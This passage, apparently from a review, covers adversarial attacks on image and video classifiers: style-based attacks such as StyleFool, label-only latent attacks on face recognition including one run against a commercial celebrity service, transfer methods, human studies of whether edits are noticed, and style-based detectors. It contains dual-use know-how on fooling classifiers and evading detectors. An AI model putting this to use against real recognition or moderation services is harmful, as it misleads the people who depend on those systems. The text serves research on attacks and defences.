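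Targeted attacks are harder because the attacker cannot see the target label's score until that label ranks first. The attacker starts from the video that supplied the style image, because that video already has the target label. They then change it step by step towards the restyled clip, keeping the target label, until the two are within 0.05 of each other.

### StyleFool's results

Cao and colleagues attacked two video networks, C3D and I3D, using 100 clips each from UCF-101 (YouTube clips of 101 actions) and HMDB-51 (film and web clips of 51 actions). StyleFool succeeded on every clip. The table compares StyleFool's average number of queries with that of V-BAD, a norm-bounded query attack and the best of the three rivals. Some of V-BAD's targeted attacks reached the query limit and failed, so three of its averages are lower bounds.

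| Victim and dataset | StyleFool, untargeted | V-BAD, untargeted | StyleFool, targeted | V-BAD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 3,811 | 12,646 | 65,066 | over 117,053 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 1,526 | 4,083 | 35,232 | over 56,767 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 6,643 | 10,437 | 30,876 | over 56,680 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 2,013 | 3,447 | 23,556 | 42,508 |

C3D misclassified over half of the restyled UCF-101 clips before the attacker added any noise. It had probably classified these clips correctly before restyling, because the same attack without restyling always needed at least 50 queries.

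The comparison with V-BAD is uneven because V-BAD must stay close to the original clip, while StyleFool only has to stay close to a restyled version of it. StyleFool also doesn't always save time, because restyling takes 21 to 28 minutes.

There is less evidence for StyleFool's way of choosing styles. In a test with 25 clips from each dataset, targeted attacks on UCF-101 took 44,096 queries when styles were chosen by both colour and target-class confidence, and 52,285 with a random style. Choosing by confidence alone took 55,534 queries, and by colour alone 77,642. Matching only colours makes the change less visible, but it seems to leave the clip further from the target class.

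Defences against noise did much worse against StyleFool:

| Defence | Measure | Three noise attacks | StyleFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT, which checks consistency between frames | AUC | 92–99% | 52–58% |
| ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the clip | Correct label restored | 74–95% | 34–53% |
| Randomised smoothing | Accuracy under attack | 34–52% | 7–13% |

The defence AdvIT did little better than guessing on StyleFool's clips, partly because Cao and colleagues added the loss against flicker with AdvIT in mind. A detector of GAN-generated images caught fewer than 30% of the clips, but this was hardly a fair test because StyleFool doesn't use a GAN. Cao and colleagues also argued that adversarial training would help little, because a defender cannot anticipate every style, but they did not test this.

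The clips had only 16 frames, less than a second of video. Longer videos change scene and lighting, which would make it harder to choose a single style image. *LogoStyleFool* (2023) avoids restyling the whole clip by adding a small restyled logo. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the logo and its style, size and position, then refines the logo's pixels through queries. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) uses a similar scheme and encourages small logos near the corners, where they cover less of the action.

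### Latent-HSJA: labels without scores

Some services return only a label. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) attacked face classifiers under this restriction. Its method, Latent-HSJA, adapts HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which works on pixels.

HSJA starts with an image that already has the target label and moves it towards the source image, the one the attacker wants to disguise. A binary search finds the decision boundary, the point where the label changes. The attacker then tries small random steps from that point, reverses the ones that lose the target label, and averages them all to get a rough direction away from the boundary. The attacker moves in that direction, searches towards the source again, and repeats the process.

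Latent-HSJA does the same with StyleGAN2 codes. An encoder network finds codes $w_{src}$ and $w_{trg}$ for the source and target faces, each with 18 × 512 numbers. Starting from $w_{trg}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\;\lVert w-w_{src}\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(G(w))=y_{trg},$$

where $G$ is the generator, $F$ the victim and $y_{trg}$ the target label. The search covers all of StyleGAN2's layers, so it can change pose and face shape as well as colour. It is an unrestricted attack but not purely a style attack.

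The image keeps the target label throughout the attack, so the success rate is 100% by construction. The attack should instead be judged by how closely the final face resembles the source. An early result may be a blend of two people, so a classifier that labels it as the target is not clearly wrong.

Na and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that recognised 307 celebrities. They used 100 randomly chosen photographs that kept the same predicted label after reconstruction. Their metrics were a face-recognition similarity score (higher is better) and LPIPS (lower is better).

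| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, face similarity | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.895 |
| Latent-HSJA, face similarity | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| HSJA, LPIPS | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| Latent-HSJA, LPIPS | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The latent search does better with few queries, but it then levels off, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search is better on both measures. Even these figures overstate how well Latent-HSJA performs, because they compare the adversarial face with StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source rather than the original photograph, and so leave out reconstruction errors.

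With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked its commercial service, which recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each gave an average similarity of 0.694 and an LPIPS of 0.125, so the faces changed more than in the laboratory test. At the $0.001 per query they quote, one attack costs about $20.

An attacker doesn't need a photograph of the target person, because a generated face could be the starting point. Na and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces with a StyleGAN trained on celebrity portraits, and their classifier matched 301 of the 307 identities to at least one face.

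### Latent Geometric Chords: keeping the original photograph

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* presents LGC, which also uses only labels but avoids the reconstruction error. If $x_0$ is the photograph and $z_s$ its latent code, the adversarial image is

$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60, the decoder reproduces it as 0.55, and the edited code gives 0.57. Latent-HSJA outputs 0.57, which combines the edit with the decoder's error. LGC adds only the difference between the two decoded values, 0.02, to the original pixel and outputs 0.62.

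LGC also changes the search, looking for the next boundary point along a semicircle in latent space whose diameter joins the photograph's code to the current boundary point. No point on the semicircle is further from the photograph's code than the current boundary point, so the change to the code never grows. A single autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) trained on ImageNet works for objects, scenes and faces, so the attacker doesn't need a GAN for each subject.

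LGC's designers argue that taking differences between decoded images doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, from $k$ to $2k$. Their proof gives $2k$ as an upper limit when both codes, $z$ and $z_s$, can vary. In an attack on one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies, so the set of possible images still has at most $k$ dimensions. The improvement must have another cause, such as keeping the photograph's own detail, the new search path or a different latent space.

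On faces, LGC did better than Latent-HSJA after 10,000 queries against an identity classifier, with an LPIPS of 0.003 compared with 0.053. But it did worse in a gender test with 1,000 queries, at 0.111 compared with 0.052. The paper also compares similarity scores of 0.9999 and 0.811. It describes the measure as structural similarity, but the second number is Na and colleagues' face-recognition score. The paper attributes Latent-HSJA's levelling off near 0.82 to reconstruction error, which cannot be right, because that score compares two generated faces.

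On ImageNet, in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, LGC's images had a structural similarity of 0.960 to the originals, compared with 0.726 for HSJA. The average $L_2$ change was 6.3 against a vision transformer and 17.1 against an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

The targeted version may need a gradient as well as labels. If its starting image doesn't have the target label, the attacker adjusts the code by gradient descent on a classification loss. The paper does not specify which classifier supplies the gradient, but an attacker without access to the victim would need a surrogate.

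LGC also moves away from style. It searches in a latent space, but the resulting changes are closer to faint noise than to a new appearance. Its untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 changed images by an average $L_2$ distance of 2.4, well below the roughly 6.1 that the usual ImageNet $L_\infty$ budget allows.

### Style as a tool for making noise transfer

An attack built on a surrogate model may overfit to the quirks of that one network. Pan and colleagues attribute the limited transfer of early norm-bounded attacks to this overfitting and to noise that common image processing easily disrupts. Two methods from 2023 use style to reduce the overfitting. They restyle images only while computing the noise. The final image is the original photograph plus norm-bounded noise, so neither method produces a style attack.

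*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Shang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Style Transfer Method (STM), which restyles the input. At each of ten steps, STM makes 20 copies of the current image in random styles and blends each equally with the original photograph. It then adds random noise to each copy and averages the surrogate's gradients over all 20. A perturbation that raises the error in many styles should depend less on any one style. The final perturbation stays within 16/255.

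Restyling can also make the surrogate misclassify the copies, which would make their gradients unreliable. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the style network so that four classifiers recognised its output more often. Blending in the original image helped further.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, STM fooled Inception-v4 90.8% of the time. The best rival, S2IM, which varies the image's frequencies instead of its style, fooled it 87.5% of the time. Against three adversarially trained networks, STM's success rates were 68.3%, 68.1% and 46.3%, compared with 58.2%, 56.2% and 34.9% for S2IM. The second comparison is stronger evidence because Inception-v4 was one of the four classifiers used to fine-tune the style network, so it wasn't entirely unseen.

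*StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) restyles the surrogate instead. A normalisation layer inserted near the surrogate's start gives each channel a new mean and standard deviation by mixing the input's with another image's, then scaling the results by random factors between 0 and 2. Unlike the feature-space attack of Xu and colleagues, which searches for damaging values of the same statistics and decodes them into a picture, StyLess draws the values at random and needs no decoder. It keeps only variants of the surrogate that still classify the clean image correctly, and each step adds the gradients of ten such variants to those of the ordinary surrogate.

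The idea came from observing that, as an ordinary attack proceeded, the error rose much faster on the surrogate than on its restyled variants. Liang and Xiao concluded that the noise was increasingly exploiting the surrogate's own style features, which other models may not share.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, StyLess raised a standard momentum attack's success rate against Inception-v3 from 59.2% to 78.9%. When StyLess was added to a stronger combination of attacks, Google's Cloud Vision service changed its top label for 85.2% of 1,000 images, up from 75.6%. StyLess also helped at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. With three surrogates together, it raised success against Inception-v3 from 67.5% to 83.2%, but against the hardest adversarially trained network only from 22.3% to 29.1%.

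Some of this gain probably comes from variety in general. Using three ordinary surrogates instead of one raised the momentum attack's success rate against Inception-v3 to 81.0%, slightly more than restyling a single surrogate did. But StyLess also improved attacks that already resized and shifted the image at random. It raised the success rate of one such attack against the same hard network from 54.6% to 72.2%, so changing the style statistics seems to add something that random resizing and shifting do not.

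### What the two routes require

| Attack | Access to the victim | What else the attacker needs | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool | Top label and score, about 1,500 to 65,000 queries on average | A collection of video frames | Restyled clip plus bounded noise |
| Latent-HSJA | Top label, up to 20,000 queries | A GAN for the subject and a starting image | Generated face |
| LGC | Top label, up to 10,000 queries | A general autoencoder, perhaps a surrogate | Photograph with a small change |
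| STM | None | A surrogate and a style-transfer network | Photograph plus noise within 16/255 |
| StyLess | None | A surrogate | Photograph plus noise within 16/255 |

Queries let the attacker check each result, but they cost money and a service can limit them. Transfer needs no contact with the victim model until the attacker submits the final image, but that image may not fool it. Cao and colleagues combined the two by making noise on a surrogate model, I3D, and then refining it with queries to the victim, C3D. Targeted attacks on UCF-101 took 130,116 queries this way and 65,066 when they started from a restyled clip instead. They conclude that a restyled clip is a better starting point than a surrogate's noise, though only the noise had a pixel limit.

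### Do models rely on style in the same way?

The most direct evidence that restyling alone can mislead classifiers comes from a control test by Ge and colleagues. They restyled photographs at random, without searching for damaging styles, and the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers fell from 91.5% to 30.5%. Individual accuracies on the restyled photographs ranged from 11.6% to 49.7%. They did not test whether people could still name the objects, so part of the drop may come from pictures that the style network made unrecognizable. Many of StyleFool's restyled clips also fooled C3D without any added noise.

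Models that share a weakness to style changes may still make different mistakes. StyleFool's targeted attacks needed 5 to 23 times as many queries as its untargeted ones, even though the style image came from the target class. Changing the style often stops a model from giving the right label but rarely makes it give a particular wrong one. Liang and Xiao's observation also suggests that the style features an attack exploits in one network may not work in another.

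The six classifiers were also all convolutional networks, and it is less clear how much they have in common with other designs. *STROKE* (2026), which tests an attack that covers about 2% of a picture, found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between these and transformers. *Natural Color Fool* showed a similar gap between VGG-19 and a vision transformer. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports particularly large gains in transfer from convolutional networks to transformers and links these gains to smooth, low-frequency changes. Its images keep their original style, so the two designs may share a weakness to broad, smooth changes in general rather than to style in particular.

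## Whether people notice the changes

If no pixel changes by more than 4 out of 255 brightness steps, people will almost certainly see the same picture. When the limit is larger, or there is none, the only way to find out whether the images look untouched is to ask people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could spot images altered by a noise attack when they knew that some were perturbed. They spotted 42% of the altered images when pixels could change by up to 16 steps, and 27.4% when the limit was 8.

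Fazlija and colleagues reviewed earlier papers on unrestricted attacks and found that many did not check whether people notice the changes, or relied on automatic quality metrics instead. They built SCOOTER to make this check and used it on six attacks.

### How the SCOOTER studies worked

Three of the attacks change colours: the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF). The other three use diffusion models: DiffAttack, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) and AdvPP, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph being attacked. All six targeted the adversarially trained ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, so faint noise was usually not enough to succeed. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, which Fazlija and colleagues picked by hand so that each showed a single ImageNet object and had no watermark, filter or other visible editing.

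In total, 346 people completed six online studies, one for each attack. Participants first had to read five colour-vision test images correctly, because colour-blind people might miss a recolouring. They then saw examples of filters, recolouring and added noise, and had to find the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these practice images with an ordinary photo editor so that participants would not practise on the attack being tested.

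In the main part, each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images were used to check that participants were paying attention. Three were so heavily corrupted that anyone looking would call them modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two of the six disqualified a participant. This screening removed many people, and in the first study only 74 of the 128 who started gave usable ratings.

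### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An attacker wants to show that attacked images look the same as real ones, but an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence that they differ. If the test finds no significant difference, the images may look alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap between the two average ratings is at least as large as some margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 rating points and used a standard method, two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out that real images score at least 0.2 points higher than attacked ones, and the other that they score at least 0.2 points lower. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.2 and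 0.2.

Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Study | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.71 | No significant difference | Not equivalent |
| Medium | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.16 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.11 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

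The small study is the risky one because its designers could report that people saw no significant difference even if the true gap were more than three times the margin.

To set the margin of 0.2, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from the first three studies and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, around an average of 0.92, so 0.2 is roughly the largest shift that the choice of participants produced by itself. The margin reflects sampling noise and doesn't establish how large a gap would matter to an attacker, so another team could defend 0.1 or 0.4. The choice of margin makes no difference for these six attacks.

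### Results for the six attacks

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test does not prove that a difference exists, just as failing an ordinary significance test does not prove sameness. But the p-value for ruling out a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been highly significant.

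Real photographs received average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the studies, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants in those two studies also spent about 8 seconds on each image instead of 6 or 7. Subtler alterations apparently made people suspicious of real photographs too, so an attack's score is hard to interpret without the score for real images. For example, the hue and saturation shift scored slightly higher than ACA, but ACA's score was closer to that of the real photographs in its study.

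In Fazlija and colleagues' figures, the attacks that fooled the model more often also tended to produce images that looked more modified. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests a trade-off between fooling the model and fooling people, though six attacks are too few to be sure. The researchers themselves conclude that success against the model does not correlate with how well the changes escape notice. Each attack also ran at default or published settings, so the comparison partly reflects how strong those settings were.

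A seventh study found the same pattern with the transfer version of the feature-space attack from *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. This version builds its images using a group of surrogate models. Only 108 images (3.6%) fooled the robust ResNet-50. They averaged −0.52, against 0.49 for real photographs, and also failed the equivalence test.

### AdvPP: a learned idea of closeness

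AdvPP had the best ratings of the six. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, built it by treating an attack as random sampling. The chance of producing an altered image $x'$ from a photograph $x$, with target label $t$, is proportional to a product:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x'\mid x,t)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x'\mid t)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x'\mid x).$$

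The factor $p_{\text{vic}}$ is large when the victim model is confident in the target label, and $p_{\text{dis}}$ is large when the altered image is close to the photograph. Because the two are multiplied, a candidate needs a reasonably high value for both. A candidate with values of 0.5 and 0.4 has a product of 0.2, so it is about 22 times as likely to be sampled as one with values of 0.9 and 0.01, whose product is 0.009.

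If closeness means squared $L_2$ distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on that one photograph, so an image counts as close if the model is likely to generate it. Like the guided diffusion attacks described earlier, AdvPP then pushes each denoising step towards the target label with strength $c$.

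In their own test, Zhang and colleagues showed people an original ImageNet photograph beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. If people could not tell, they would be wrong half the time.

| Attack | People chose wrongly | Success on an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP, $c=5$ | 31.2% | 84.5% |
| AdvPP, $c=10$ | 28.3% | 88.4% |
| AdvPP, $c=20$ | 25.4% | 91.3% |
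| cAdv | 16.9% | 93.3% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 90.4% |
| NCF | 2.6% | 94.2% |

The three AdvPP rows show the same trade-off within a single attack. People picked out the altered picture about seven times in ten, although Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as "minimally detectable".

How researchers phrase the question can change the answer a great deal. When Bhattad and colleagues asked people which of two pictures was more realistic, they chose the one altered by cAdv nearly half the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked which picture a computer had modified, people mistook the original for the altered one only 16.9% of the time. The two studies also used different photographs, but an attack is probably harder to hide from people looking for signs of editing than from people choosing the more realistic picture.

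### Automatic quality metrics

Human studies cost money (about £215 per attack in SCOOTER), so many researchers measure naturalness by computer. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists FID, LPIPS and structural similarity as the image metrics in use. Fazlija and colleagues ran eight metrics on their attacked images and combined the rankings into one score. NCF, the attack people noticed most, came first by a wide margin with 31 points, while AdvPP, which they noticed least, came fifth with 17.

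Part of this reversal may come from how many images each attack supplied. One metric, the Fréchet distance (the calculation behind FID), tends to be too large when there are few images. Judging by their success rates, NCF supplied about 2,735 attacked images and AdvPP supplied 241. NCF had the best distance (147) and AdvPP the worst (1,865). The hue and saturation shift had the second-fewest images and the second-worst distance. NCF's lead on this metric would probably have been smaller if every attack had supplied the same number of images.

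A second test avoids this problem. Fazlija and colleagues checked whether 15 metrics ranked individual images as people did. The metrics, which include LPIPS and structural similarity, compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but below 0.14 for ACA, NCF and AdvPP, and slightly negative for cAdv. No metric did well across all six attacks, so a good automatic score is little evidence that people would mistake an altered image for an untouched photograph.

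Image generators may eventually provide a better measure. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) edited pictures and measured how much the edits raised the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators. For faces with flipped eyes and mouths, the increase correlated with the drop in people's naturalness ratings at up to 0.84. For scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or light directions, the correlation was up to 0.64. The best generators' errors matched people's ratings more closely than standard quality metrics did. However, Fukiage didn't test adversarial images, and a diffusion-based attack might score well on this measure simply because a similar generator made its pictures.

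### GPT-4o as a screen

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles text and images, to rate each image separately on the same scale. Its instructions were based on those for the human raters.

| Images | Correctly rated | GPT-4o's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95.8% | 1.81 | 0.87 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
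| Hue and saturation shift | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

"Correctly rated" means a positive rating for a real photograph and a negative one for an attacked image. GPT-4o did well on the attacks that people also found obvious, but on average it rated AdvPP's images as real, while people leaned towards rating them as modified. Rating the whole set of photographs cost about $4.90, so GPT-4o is a cheap way to rule out attacks that people would easily notice. If it rates the images as real, the researchers still need a human study. Newer models may be better at this.

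### Reasons the changes may be less visible elsewhere

The attacks probably looked worse because the model they targeted was robust. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the flaws of NCF and cAdv were more pronounced in their own images than in the examples printed in the original papers. They suggest that the original researchers may have picked flattering examples, or that a robust model requires larger edits. AdvPP succeeded at least 84.5% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 but 8.1% of the time against the robust model, which was a much harder target.

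A small study with undefended models also suggests this. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight people viewed single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 19.0% for the paper's own attack and 11.5% and 19.2% for two noise attacks. They called 91.5% of clean photographs original, and by that standard they noticed many of DiffAttack's changes. DiffAttack looks almost undetectable when its rate is compared with 50%, which the paper gives as the chance level.

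Unlike people casually looking through photographs, the SCOOTER raters were also prompted to look closely for changes. The study's advertisement asked, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Participants had just practised on modified pictures, half of the images they rated had been attacked, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers.

SCOOTER did not test AdvCam, tAdv, ColorFool or any GAN-based attack. Its question would also not suit a printed AdvCam pattern, because a photograph of a sign with adversarial stains is a genuine, unedited photograph. "Definitely real" would be the right answer however strange the stains looked.

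### Unmodified, plausible or unnoticed

An attacker might care about more than whether a picture looks unmodified. An object may also have to look plausible in its setting, as a stained traffic sign does, or escape the notice of someone who isn't looking for anything wrong. Which of these matters depends on who sees the image. Gilmer and colleagues describe the willing audience of a pirated boxing match and neutral third parties who come across a compromising photograph on social media. Neither group needs to believe that the picture is unedited.

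AdvCam's raters judged whether images were "natural and realistic", which is closer to plausibility, and raters in the main camouflage study chose the vehicle that best matched a style reference. Other recent studies tested only whether the content was still recognisable. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, add a secondary object to the background of a picture to help the attack. Raters chose the picture's main subject from four labels, and the majority vote was correct for 5,398 of 5,400 images. This is strong evidence that people still recognise the subject, but the pictures could still look edited. In a third of the images, the added object belonged to the target class, so a model that gives the target label is naming something that really is in the picture. Fazlija and colleagues excluded photographs with several ImageNet objects for this reason.

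*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes altering exercise images so that AI models get the answers wrong but students can still use the images. Three annotators compared 300 altered images with their originals. Excluding "unsure" answers, 97.8% of their judgements were that both images had the same answerable content. The paper also reports an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, which is still rare in this field. That test covered how people would answer the exercises, not how the images looked.

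There is much less evidence about people who aren't looking for changes. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) presents an attack that changes a picture's illumination. Its raters saw each image for only two seconds and noticed the changes less than those of two rival attacks, but they had been asked to score artefacts. The closest example is a study of sound, *GhostPrefix* (2026), in which 20 people listened to clips that included adversarial ones, believing that all were normal recordings of everyday noises. But they still had to rate how unusual each clip was, which invites suspicion.

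Inattention may help an attacker most when the attack changes the lighting. Fukiage cites experiments in which people overlooked large errors in shadows, reflections and the direction of light. By contrast, the recolourings in SCOOTER were easy to see, at least for people who were searching. To find out what a driver or a casual viewer would miss, researchers would have to give people another task, such as following a route, and ask only afterwards whether anything had looked odd.

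## Detection by latent style changes

*Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2022) proposes VASA, a detector that uses style changes to find adversarial examples. If a generator redraws an unaltered photograph of a face with a slightly broader smile, a classifier that recognises people should still output the same identity. The same small change to an adversarial example often removes the false label. VASA therefore makes many altered copies of an input and rejects the input if too few of them keep its label. Wang and colleagues tested it on attacks that add faint noise, not on style attacks, and mostly assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector.

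### Earlier detectors that alter the input

Several older detectors also change an image and check how the prediction changes. The detector by Roth and colleagues, which the feature-space attack evaded, adds random noise. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) removes detail by storing each colour value with fewer bits or by smoothing neighbouring pixels. It flags the image if the classifier's output changes by more than a threshold.

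With three bits, every value rounds to one of eight levels from 0 to 1, spaced 1/7 apart. A pixel at 0.30 rounds to 0.286 with or without 0.02 of adversarial noise, so rounding removes the noise. A pixel at 0.35 also rounds to 0.286, but with the same noise it rounds to 0.429, which enlarges the noise about sevenfold. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a poorly designed squeezer may enlarge a perturbation this way. Even so, Xu, Evans and Qi detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms. The eleven attacks in that test were not designed to evade the detector.

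*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder trained only on clean images. The autoencoder should reconstruct clean images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the first detector rejects any image $x$ whose reconstruction error $\lVert x-ae(x)\rVert$ is too large. A second detector, for attacks that leave this error small, compares the classifier's probabilities for $x$ with its probabilities for the reconstruction $ae(x)$.

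Classifiers are often so confident that the second comparison shows almost no difference. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are 10 and 0 on the image, and 4 and 0 on the reconstruction. The first class gets a probability of 0.99995 on the image and 0.98 on the reconstruction. Meng and Chen divide the scores by a constant before computing the probabilities. With a constant of 10, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.60, which are easier to tell apart. If an image passes the detectors, MagNet sends its reconstruction to the classifier. On MNIST, MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of adversarial images from nine of ten attacks. But *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes later work in which MagNet was less effective against attacks that limit the $L_1$ norm, the total size of the pixel changes, even when the attacker did not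 know about MagNet.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a GAN. The defender uses gradient descent from several random starting codes to find the code whose generated image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead of the input. The distance between the two images can also serve as a detection score. When Samangouei and colleagues lengthened the search from 400 to 1,600 steps, accuracy on clean digits rose from 98.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy under attack fell from 93.3% to 90.8%, because the generated image began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) adds that adversarial examples made with a generative model may defeat this kind of defence, since they contain no separate noise to remove.

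The detector most like VASA uses rotation. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) made 45 versions of each image by combining nine small shifts with five angles. They trained a small network to separate clean images from adversarial ones using the classifier's raw scores for all 45 versions. It detected nearly 99% of C&W images from attackers who were unaware of the detector. C&W has a setting that pushes an image further into the wrong class, and images made with a high setting more often kept their false label when rotated. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* (2019) measured how much a classifier's output changed after a single horizontal flip, and this separated adversarial ImageNet images from natural ones well.

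VASA keeps the many copies but changes style instead of position. In its main version it also needs no adversarial examples for training.

### Encoding and refining the image

VASA is an autoencoder built around StyleGAN2. It starts with inversion, in which an encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a first guess at its latent code, $w_0=E(x)$. The code has 18 × 512 numbers for a face and 20 for a digit.

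The encoder's guess alone tends to lose freckles, fine lines and the exact hairline. VASA therefore refines the code over 700 steps of gradient descent, together with the generator's noise inputs $b$, known as noise maps. There are 17 of these at the full resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_P\,\text{LPIPS}\big(G(w,b),x\big)+\lambda_M\lVert G(w,b)-x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j}L_{i,j}.$$

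The first term uses a trained network to measure visual difference, and the second measures pixel difference. Wang and colleagues weight the three terms equally. During the first 350 steps, they also add decreasing amounts of random noise to the code to help the search avoid a poor solution.

The last term stops the noise maps from storing the picture itself. It runs over every noise map $i$ and over smaller averaged versions $j$ of each. If $n$ is one such map, with $r$ by $r$ positions $(u,v)$, its penalty is

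$$L_{i,j}=\Big(\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{u,v}n_{u,v}\,n_{u-1,v}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{u,v}n_{u,v}\,n_{u,v-1}\Big)^2.$$

In purely random noise, neighbouring values are unrelated, so their products average about zero and the penalty is also about zero. If all the values are 1, or all are −1, both averages are 1 and their squares add up to a penalty of 2. A checkerboard of 1 and −1 gets the same penalty, because both averages are −1 and squaring removes the sign. The maps can therefore hold randomly scattered freckles but not the outline of a nose. Adversarial noise with little spatial pattern might also get past this penalty.

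### Finding a style axis

The defender next needs a direction in latent space along which only one attribute changes. To find such directions, Wang and colleagues used labels from a commercial image-recognition service that scores faces for attributes such as expression, glasses and head angle.

The simplest method is to take two faces, divide the difference between their codes by the difference between their smile scores, and average the result over many pairs. Logistic regression is more efficient. The defender splits the faces at the median smile score, labels the lower half 0 and the upper half 1, and fits

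$$P(\text{upper half}\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s\cdot w+a)}}.$$

This probability rises fastest in the direction of the fitted weights $s$, so $s$ serves as the style axis. Editing does not use the offset $a$.

An edited copy is then

$$x_i=G(w^*+\gamma_i s),\qquad \gamma_i\in[-\eta\,\sigma_{style},\;\eta\,\sigma_{style}],$$

where $w^*$ is the refined code, $\sigma_{style}$ is the spread of the attribute in the labelled data, and $\eta$ limits the size of the shift. The default for $\eta$ is 25%. As a toy example, take a code with only two numbers, $w^*=(1.0,\,0.5)$, a smile axis of $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and a spread of 2. Shifts may then run from −0.5 to 0.5. The largest gives the code $(1.4,\,0.8)$ and a broader smile, while the smallest gives $(0.6,\,0.2)$ and a more serious face.

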